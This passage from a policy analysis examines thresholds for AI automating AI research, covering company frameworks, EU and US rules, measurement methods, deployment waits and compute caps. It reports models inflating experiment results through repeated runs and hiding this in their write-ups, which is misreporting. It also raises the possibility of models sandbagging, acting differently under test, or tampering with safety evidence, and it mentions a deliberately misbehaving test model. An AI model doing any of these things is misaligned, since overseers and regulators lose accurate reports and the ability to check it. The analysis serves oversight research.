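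At 1.8 times the normal speed, the gain is about 52. At METR's figure of 1.97, it is about 76.

Under the Greenblatt formula, a company with a fixed number of chips would need about 3.5 times the research labour to double the speed of software progress (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5), so doubling the output of its researchers would not be enough.

Anthropic's policy also contains a minor rule that depends on how a model is used. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model that the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", even if it never sells that model.

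### From a junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's 2025 threshold was much lower. In March 2025, the company split its AI research threshold into two levels, according to its log of changes. Models would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, when they could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level when they could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined gain from more compute and better methods.

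By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower level. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter precautions.

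Anthropic also changed the consequences of reaching the threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

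This argument has some merit, but the change that removed a promise also left the company with a threshold that was harder to reach. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and objected that its argument did not account for the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. An entry-level threshold would have given some warning of such acceleration.

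Anthropic has also changed what it compares progress with. In February 2026 its policy described compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress. The current version drops the fixed dates and instead requires Anthropic to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. This better fits the concern about AI speeding up AI research, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

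### A threshold met in advance

In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its business risks to investors. In an amended prospectus of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the version filed eight days later, in which Anthropic considered the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and on how fast it was progressing overall, although it had not seen current models reach it.

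The day before, Anthropic had published a technical report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model, saying that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The technical report assesses one model, while the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go.

Anthropic has good reason to count expected progress, because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened. It admits in the prospectus that it has missed an acceleration this way before.

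But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. The prospectus does not name the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration that Anthropic expects. METR saw forecasts of future models' scores but could not share them because Anthropic redacted them.

It was unclear whether even the measured part of the threshold had been met. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold on 15 July, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's speedup was plausibly anywhere from roughly 1.3 to 3, so nobody could have shown whether it was just under or just over 2.

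### What Anthropic has to do now

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down or stop. It is free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as it made explicit in April. Its own plan has five parts:

- It will finish ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. It calls this "eyes on everything".
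- It will examine its models systematically for bad tendencies, partly by studying their inner workings and partly by trying to fool its own tests.
- It will improve its internal testing until its staff find more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
- It will report on all of this, subject to review by at least one independent expert body.

Its recommendations for the industry go further. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, could do much more harm by using or stealing its models. This would probably require security near level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop most operations by the leading state hackers. The developer should also show that insiders, including the chief executive, could not misuse the models. AI may by then have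 written much of the safety evidence, so the developer should consider whether its models have tampered with that evidence.

The early declaration makes one duty unclear. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold. But it has declared the threshold met without naming any model that meets it. A strict reader could argue that the mandatory review does not apply yet, although Anthropic's plan includes outside review anyway.

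Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that the company is considering whether to require people to review and approve certain decisions, which it has not yet named.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 levels

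OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reached the "Critical" level if it could fully automate AI research. The framework defined this as either an agent that outperformed human research scientists or a pace of improvement, sustained for several months, at which a jump as large as that from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 took a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

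OpenAI's High threshold is a capability rule, and its Critical threshold combines a capability rule with a speed rule. At High, OpenAI would strengthen its security. At Critical, it would halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. This consequence is much heavier than Anthropic's, but Critical also required much faster progress. If AI normally improved ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, five times the normal rate would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year (9⁵), compared with 81-fold (9²) at Anthropic's threshold.

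Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two levels for AI research. The acceleration level, partly a use rule and partly a speed rule, covered models that people had used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The automation level, a capability rule, covered models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both levels called for stronger protection of the model weights. Google DeepMind also said it would review the safety case before large-scale internal use of models at these levels, rather than waiting for a public release.

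The three companies therefore disagreed about how much acceleration matters and what to compare it with. A law requiring each company to follow its own framework would hold them to different limits.

### The EU's code and the research exemption

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, including people losing control of a model. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the abilities to consider when looking for such risks, but it sets no threshold for that ability. Each company defines its own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and explains how the company will respond at each tier.

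It is less clear when these duties begin. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. It also excludes models made and used solely for scientific research. Read broadly, these exemptions would cover most AI R&D automation.

The "sole purpose" exemption would rarely help frontier companies, because they usually train general models that they also intend to sell. The exemption for work before release matters more. A recital, which guides interpretation but does not bind by itself, adds that the duties on models should not apply to models used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this covers an unreleased model that only designs its successor, but a regulator could reply that the successor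 is the product, so the work is essential to it.

A company has a weaker case for exemption once it sells a model in the EU. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess risks from the model's development and use as well as from its sale, and could hardly leave out thousands of copies training the next version. The exemption therefore leaves the largest gap before release, when a model is newest, and that gap might last indefinitely if a company kept its best model for itself.

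### What the states require

California's SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. A large developer must publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

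These duties depend on the developer's revenue and training compute, and they are the same whether agents do 5% of the research or all of it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Very fast AI progress doesn't count by itself, so the law would require a company to act on the speed of its research only if the company connected that speed to one of these outcomes.

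SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 through separate documents, so it can change its voluntary threshold without necessarily changing its obligations under California law.

In the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, "deploying" a model included using it, except for use necessary to train or develop that model. The exception did not clearly cover using one model to build another. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, which relies on disclosure.

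In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) described both acts as transparency laws and called for stricter rules, including mandatory testing and a power to block or reverse a model's release. A check at release would still come late for research automation, because the developer could already have been using the model for months.

California may soon ask companies for more detail. On 16 November 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency sent the governor a report on strengthening California's AI safety laws. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the report recommended requiring companies to report automation levels much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. Using Epoch AI's scale, Anthropic reports that more than 90% of its AI research work is at level 3, where people and AI "collaborate", or higher. It also reports that Claude works fully autonomously (level 5) in none of the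 categories the company measured.

Such a reporting duty needs agreed definitions but no cut-off, which makes it easier to write than a limit. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide average can hide a closed loop, meaning a line of research that runs almost without people. Suppose two companies each have 20 lines of research and report that agents lead 25% of the work. Agents at the first company lead a quarter of the tasks in every line. Agents at the second lead every task in five lines and none in the rest. Only the second company has closed loops, but both report the same average. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report each type of task separately and flag any line of research that agents lead throughout.

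### Bills in Congress and the White House Accord

Three bills would give the federal government more power over frontier AI. All were still proposals in November 2026.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to publish safety frameworks and would provide for independent bodies to verify the developers' claims. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce use emergency powers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) the same day. It would give emergency authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and officials there would use the results to "develop recommended containment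 protocols" and contingency plans.

Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules recognise the danger of losing control of AI, but mostly do not require companies to disclose how much research they have handed to agents. This limits what emergency powers could achieve, because a minister or secretary who can order a shutdown still needs to know that something has gone wrong, and automated research may give no outward sign. A bipartisan bill that Representative George Whitesides announced in August 2026 comes closer to addressing this gap, since its stated purpose is to monitor self-improving AI systems.

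The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is one of several recent documents showing interest in letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues count it among measures that mostly do not require these evaluators, or government assessors, to examine the handover of research to AI agents. They propose that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, write a common reporting standard. Companies currently choose which figures to publish and when.

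### One company, several answers

Suppose agents do 95% of the research tasks at a company, people still choose the direction, and AI progress there runs at 1.8 times its earlier rate. Most people would say this company has automated its research, but the definitions differ on whether it has.

| Threshold | Kind of rule | Has the company crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2025, entry-level research | Capability | Probably |
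| Anthropic 2026, replacement test | Capability | Not shown |
| Anthropic 2026, acceleration test | Speed | Not yet, unless it expects to reach 2 |
| OpenAI 2025, High | Capability | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI 2025, Critical | Capability or speed | Not on speed; full automation not shown |
| Google DeepMind 2025, acceleration | Use and speed | Depends on "substantially" |
| Google DeepMind 2025, automation | Capability | Not shown |
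| California's SB 53 | No automation threshold | Same duties at any level of automation |

OpenAI's thresholds are the easiest to apply. Agents that do 95% of the tasks surely help a researcher as much as a good engineer would, so the company has passed the High threshold. It has not reached Critical, because a jump between models that used to take 20 weeks now takes about 11, and Critical would require it to take four.

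The replacement test is harder to apply because it depends on what agents could do, which the 95% figure doesn't measure. People may choose the research direction because the models are bad at it, or because managers prefer to keep the decision even though the models would choose just as well. In the second case the company has crossed Anthropic's threshold, but an observer couldn't distinguish it from the first by watching the daily work.

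The 95% threshold could describe very different companies. On a list of 60 tasks, agents would do 57, but the three left to people could take up most of a researcher's week. The percentage also depends on what counts as doing a task. In August 2026, Anthropic was already above 90% if collaborating under close direction counts, but at 26% if agents must lead the task from a general request.

Anthropic's acceleration test compares the company's current rate of progress with its rate without AI, so the 1.8-fold increase over its earlier rate has to be adjusted for any AI help it already had. If that help had made the earlier research 12% faster, the company is now running at 1.8 × 1.12, or about 2.02 times the rate without AI, which is just above the required doubling. But it must also double the fastest long stretch of progress it ever had without much AI help. If that stretch ran at 1.2 times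 the no-AI rate, the company has reached only about 1.7 times its old record and does not meet the test.

The company would then have to decide how much of the increase came from AI. Anthropic's test is whether it is "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, with no percentage specified. If the company had also doubled its chips that year, two teams could honestly disagree about whether to credit the AI agents or the chips.

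Finally, the company could cross the threshold just by changing its forecast. Its managers can declare the threshold met today if they expect the next model to bring the rate to 2, as Anthropic did, or report that it has not been met if they expect progress to level off. A regulator with the same data would have no firm basis for overruling either decision.

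## How can one test whether the threshold has been crossed?

A regulator could test the model or measure the company. It can test a model before the model does any research, but the result only shows what the model does under test conditions. Measurements of a company show what its agents do in practice, though often after the change has happened. Anthropic's replacement test, for whether models could do the work of its research staff, requires evidence about the models, while its acceleration test requires evidence about the company.

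### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert would take on each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

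chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so a model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours. The model may finish them much faster. An 80% success rate requires shorter tasks, a quarter as long if k is 1.

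The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

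Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a law applied after a tenfold rise, the amount of progress needed to trigger it would depend heavily on the starting horizon.

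METR itself is cautious about what these tests show about AI research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model did so well that the tasks could not put an upper limit on its ability. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

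The November update added more tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

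### Can a model invent a training method?

Designing a useful experiment takes more than finishing a task that someone else has specified. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which each model had to do a whole research project, inventing a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

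GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 100 GPUs running for 30 hours, and had no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

Epoch AI scored them by the share of SDPO's improvement that they achieved:

share of gain = (model's score − baseline) ÷ (SDPO's score − baseline)

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 70, for example, a new method that scored 53 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

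Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and some of its improvement came from outside the permitted approach. Comparing scores after similar training times and counting only what the rules allowed reduced the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

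Both models overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. The transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns. A regulator who relied on reports written by a company's agents could therefore get the wrong answer even if nobody at the company intended to mislead.

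Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, and Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up. Neither matched the original, which suggests that models still have difficulty carrying out an idea even when they know it. Once the answer is in the training data, the test partly measures memory, so a regulator would need a supply of results that no model had seen.

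Epoch AI's results are good evidence that the models tested could not replace a research staff. They are weaker evidence about whether the models could speed up research, because agents can help a company do that without producing original ideas.

### What a company could count

To find out how much research agents do in practice, someone has to look at the company. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research centre GovAI, propose 14 metrics, and recommend using several together because each has its own weaknesses. The main ones for a threshold are:

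| Metric | What it measures | Who could collect it | When it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research evaluations | Models' skill at tasks such as replicating papers | Companies and outside testers | Early |
| Comparison trials | Results of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams | Companies and outside researchers | Early |
| Permission lists | What agents may do with and without approval | Companies | Early, or as work changes |
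| Researchers' time | Hours people spend on each activity | Companies, with software from outside groups | As work changes |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as starting a training run | Companies, reporting privately to governments | As work changes |
| Use of computing power | How much goes to each research activity | Companies; outsiders can estimate it | As work changes |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies, reporting privately to governments | Late |
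| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | Companies; outsiders can estimate it | Late |

Chan and colleagues call the evaluations leading indicators, because a model has to be able to do research before it can take over research. Spending and headcount would probably change last, since a company is unlikely to reorganise its budget or hiring until it has seen agents do the work. A list of what agents are permitted to do could change sooner. Letting agents start expensive experiments without asking is a sign of more automation, even before they have started many.

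The comparison trials come closest to Anthropic's replacement test. Suppose a company gives the same 50 research tasks to people, to agents, and to people working with agents. If the agents alone do as well as the mixed teams, people are adding nothing measurable on those tasks. If the mixed teams do better, it may be because people caught the agents' mistakes, which is useful oversight, or because they did half of the tasks themselves, which is little evidence about oversight. These trials are expensive because the company has to recruit skilled researchers, and the result depends on how skilled they are.

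Capital share is much easier to calculate but harder to interpret. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on the rest of its research has a capital share of 75%. If it triples its computing budget and changes nothing else, the share rises to 90%. It might have bought the chips to run thousands of research agents, or to do one very large training run designed entirely by people. Data on how it used the chips would help distinguish these cases, since automation should shift computing power towards running models inside the company.

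Most of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some metrics and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, but they can't see which decisions a company has handed to its agents.

### From AL0 to AL5

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a shorter list: how much research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. For the first, the company uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, whose levels Pistillo and colleagues label AL0 to AL5.

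Suppose a training run has crashed. At AL0, an engineer repairs it without AI. At AL1 and AL2, the engineer still leads the work but gets increasing help from AI, such as having a model explain an error message. At AL3, an agent searches the logs and writes a fix, but the engineer directs it closely and combines its outputs. At AL4, the engineer asks for a repair, and the agent does most of the work under supervision. At AL5, the agent detects the crash, repairs the run and restarts it with little or no human involvement.

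The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because it separates Anthropic's figures of over 90% and 26%. The engineer and the agent may pass the crashed run back and forth several times, so two honest people could classify the same repair differently. A regulator would need worked examples for each level, and might have to check a sample of the company's classifications.

Another measure is how often AI agents succeed at research tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In September, OpenAI had announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, because a system that can do some long tasks with direction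 may still fail at many shorter ones alone.

The average success rate also depends on which tasks people give the agents. OpenAI's success rates were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. A company with those rates that gave its agents equal numbers of each task would report an average of 52%. If it moved to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average would rise to 68%, even though the agents had not improved at either. The average can also fall without the agents getting worse, when researchers come to trust them and give them harder work. For a legal threshold, the company would have to report results separately by type and length of task, or use a fixed mix of tasks.

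### Why a score can mislead

Tests favour work that a computer can check. A program can run code and test whether it works, so developers can train models on millions of such problems, but nobody can check a new research direction that way. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify, and warned that it might not extend to other work. Chan and colleagues point out that real research also has vaguer goals and needs coordination between projects. A rising score may therefore show that automation is getting closer without showing how close it is.

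The gap between benchmark results and performance in real work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that time horizons inferred from benchmarks, at an 80% success rate, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google found. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from an index of other scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but they are far larger than the error of 2.3 times in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

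Some measures also stop being useful as AI improves. Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic had passed 90% by November, so it has little room to rise, even if Claude goes from writing code that people plan to planning the research itself. Tests reach a similar ceiling when models solve nearly every task in them. To show that a model is below a threshold, a tester needs tasks that the model fails.

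Harder tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. With public models already at 27 hours, that set might not provide an upper limit on their abilities for long.

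Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training, avoids the need for human-timed tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much research they can do.

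The tools and budget a tester provides can change the score too. Epoch AI gave each model thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for a whole project. At OpenAI, the researchers who use coding agents most run up bills of $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A model that fails with a small budget might succeed with a larger one, or with software that lets several agents check each other's work. A regulator could fix one standard set-up, which would make scores comparable but might miss what a company can do with its own tools. Testing at several budgets would show whether the model's score was still rising at the largest one.

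Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which Chan and colleagues warn can make them seem better behaved than they are. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard behavioural tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. A test of research skill would have a similar problem if a model did badly on purpose to stay below a threshold. Testers have some chance of noticing a model doing so if they can read its reasoning, as METR (2026) could in its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

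That assessment also shows how much outside testers depend on the company. METR had ten business days of access and ran a few of its own tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's text before METR signed off on it.

In METR's larger study of acceleration at Anthropic, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on what was removed. Lawmakers could write the same right into law. Readers would then know which conclusions they have to take on trust, although they still couldn't check the removed evidence themselves.

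### A trigger with an annual test

Even a good test describes a model only as it is on the day of the test. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that faster AI progress could outpace people's ability to measure it.

Suppose lawmakers want to restrict research with any model whose time horizon exceeds 40 hours, about one working week. The test result could be half or double the true figure. A company's best horizon doubles every four months, slightly slower than METR's latest estimate, so it grows eightfold in a year.

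The company tests its best model in January and measures a horizon of 39 hours, so the restriction does not apply. By the following January, the company will have a model with a horizon of 312 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, if that figure is accurate, and 624 hours if the true figure was 78.

To stay below the limit between tests, the regulator would have to act at a lower score:

action level = L ÷ (m × 2^(t ÷ d))

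Here L is the limit, m is the error factor, t is the number of months between tests and d is the doubling time in months. For an annual test, the action level is 40 ÷ (2 × 8), or 2.5 hours.

| Time between tests | Highest true horizon before the next test, if the regulator acts only at 40 hours | Action level that keeps it below 40 hours | How early the lower level could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
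| 12 months | 640 hours | 2.5 hours | 20 months |
| 6 months | 226 hours | 7.1 hours | 14 months |
| 3 months | 135 hours | 11.9 hours | 11 months |
| 1 month | 95 hours | 16.8 hours | 9 months |

The last column shows how long caution could keep a company under restriction before its model reaches 40 hours. A model that scores 2.5 hours might have a true horizon of only 1.25 hours, and it would then take five doublings, or 20 months, to reach 40. Testing every month reduces this to nine months, but eight of those come from the error in the test. If better tests cut the error factor from 2 to 1.4, the eight months would become about four.

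Real tests can be much less precise than this. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly everything in the test. With a four-month doubling time, it covers almost 15 months of progress. It extends well above a 40-hour limit, even though the central estimate is well below that limit.

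Lawmakers would therefore have to decide who bears the risk of a poor test. They could require the company to show that even the top of the range is below the limit. An imprecise result would then restrict the company's research, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. If the regulator instead has to show that even the bottom of the range is above the limit, the company can carry on when the result is imprecise.

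The doubling time could also change, for example because of automated research. If it fell to two months, ability would grow 64-fold between annual tests. A model that scored just under 2.5 hours but had a true horizon of almost 5 could have a successor at nearly 320 hours by the next test.

Lawmakers could require a test before a company first uses each new model for research, rather than on a fixed schedule. They would need testers with enough staff to keep up, since METR says it sometimes measures models late or skips them because of its limited capacity. The company would also have to repeat the test after major changes to its tools, because such changes can make a model better at research without new training.

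## What would be restricted once the threshold is crossed?

When Anthropic crosses its own threshold, it has to improve its security and monitoring, but it can automate as much research as before. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would limit the research itself. Amodei wants companies to wait before they use a new model for AI research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants to cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable. IFP wants the government to plan how it would steer chips and researchers into other work if automated research became too dangerous.

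Only IFP's plan depends on a threshold for automated research. Amodei's wait would start whenever a company trained a significantly better model, and the AI Futures Project wants its cap to start in January 2027, whatever AI can do by then. Lawmakers could tie either one to such a threshold, for example by applying the cap only to companies whose agents lead most of the research.

### The waiting period

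Under Amodei's proposal, quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could make this period much longer. The company could still sell the model. Amodei presents the wait as a way to separate routine uses of AI, such as filtering data, from a model building its successor without people understanding how.

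This wording does not specify how much better a model has to be, when the delay starts or who has to wait. If only the model's maker has to wait, a rival could buy access and use the model for AI research on the day it goes on sale. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore distinguishes delays that apply only inside the company from "uniform" delays that also apply to outside users.

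A post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that the company send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the weights. For a set number of days afterwards, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

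These terms are stricter than Anthropic's because every department, including accounting, would have to wait for the new model. But nobody would have to decide which internal projects count as AI research. The company could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would let improved methods accumulate unused, and the company could then apply them all at once.

Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, and Amodei has said the company may lengthen it over time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month, and their price had dipped below the original $83 the week before the announcement.

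Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work and that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". According to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It probably did much less to slow AI progress, because research continued during the delay. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

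### Why a wait costs so little

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the best model they already use. Gould and Bostock explain that this model is only slightly behind the new one, so the research slows a little instead of stopping.

Take a company that needs 120 days of research with model A to produce model B. Each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, and each successor takes the same amount of work. Without a waiting period, the company starts using B at once and finishes model C 100 days later (120 ÷ 1.2). With a 60-day wait, it uses A for the first 60 days and gets half of the work done. B does the other half in 50 days, so C takes 110 days. The wait lasts 60 days, but the company loses only 10:

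time lost = length of wait × (1 − speed with old model ÷ speed with new model)

= 60 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2) = 10 days

| Model finished | No wait | 60-day wait | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Day 120 | Day 120 | 0 days |
| C | Day 220 | Day 230 | 10 days |
| D | Day 303 | Day 323 | 20 days |
| E | Day 373 | Day 403 | 30 days |

The delays add up because the company has to wait again after each model. A 14-day wait would set the company back a little over two days per model. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would set it back 30 days per model, so the rule matters more when models improve in large jumps.

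The wait also matters more when models arrive quickly. In this example, the company would finish model G before the wait on F ended, so F would contribute nothing to G. However fast progress became, researchers could never use a model less than 60 days old. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod" in this sense, after the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps a chain reaction from running away. The wait does little to slow research at its current speed, but it limits how quickly one improvement can lead to the next.

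### A cap on research computing power

The AI Futures Project would restrict the chips instead of the model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that companies move much of the power away from capabilities research. They illustrate the change with an invented company:

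| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If the company trains its models on some of what it produces for customers, the computing used to produce that material also counts as capabilities work. This raises the company's total before the change from 64% to 66%. The AI Futures Project bases its main estimate on a cap of 15%.

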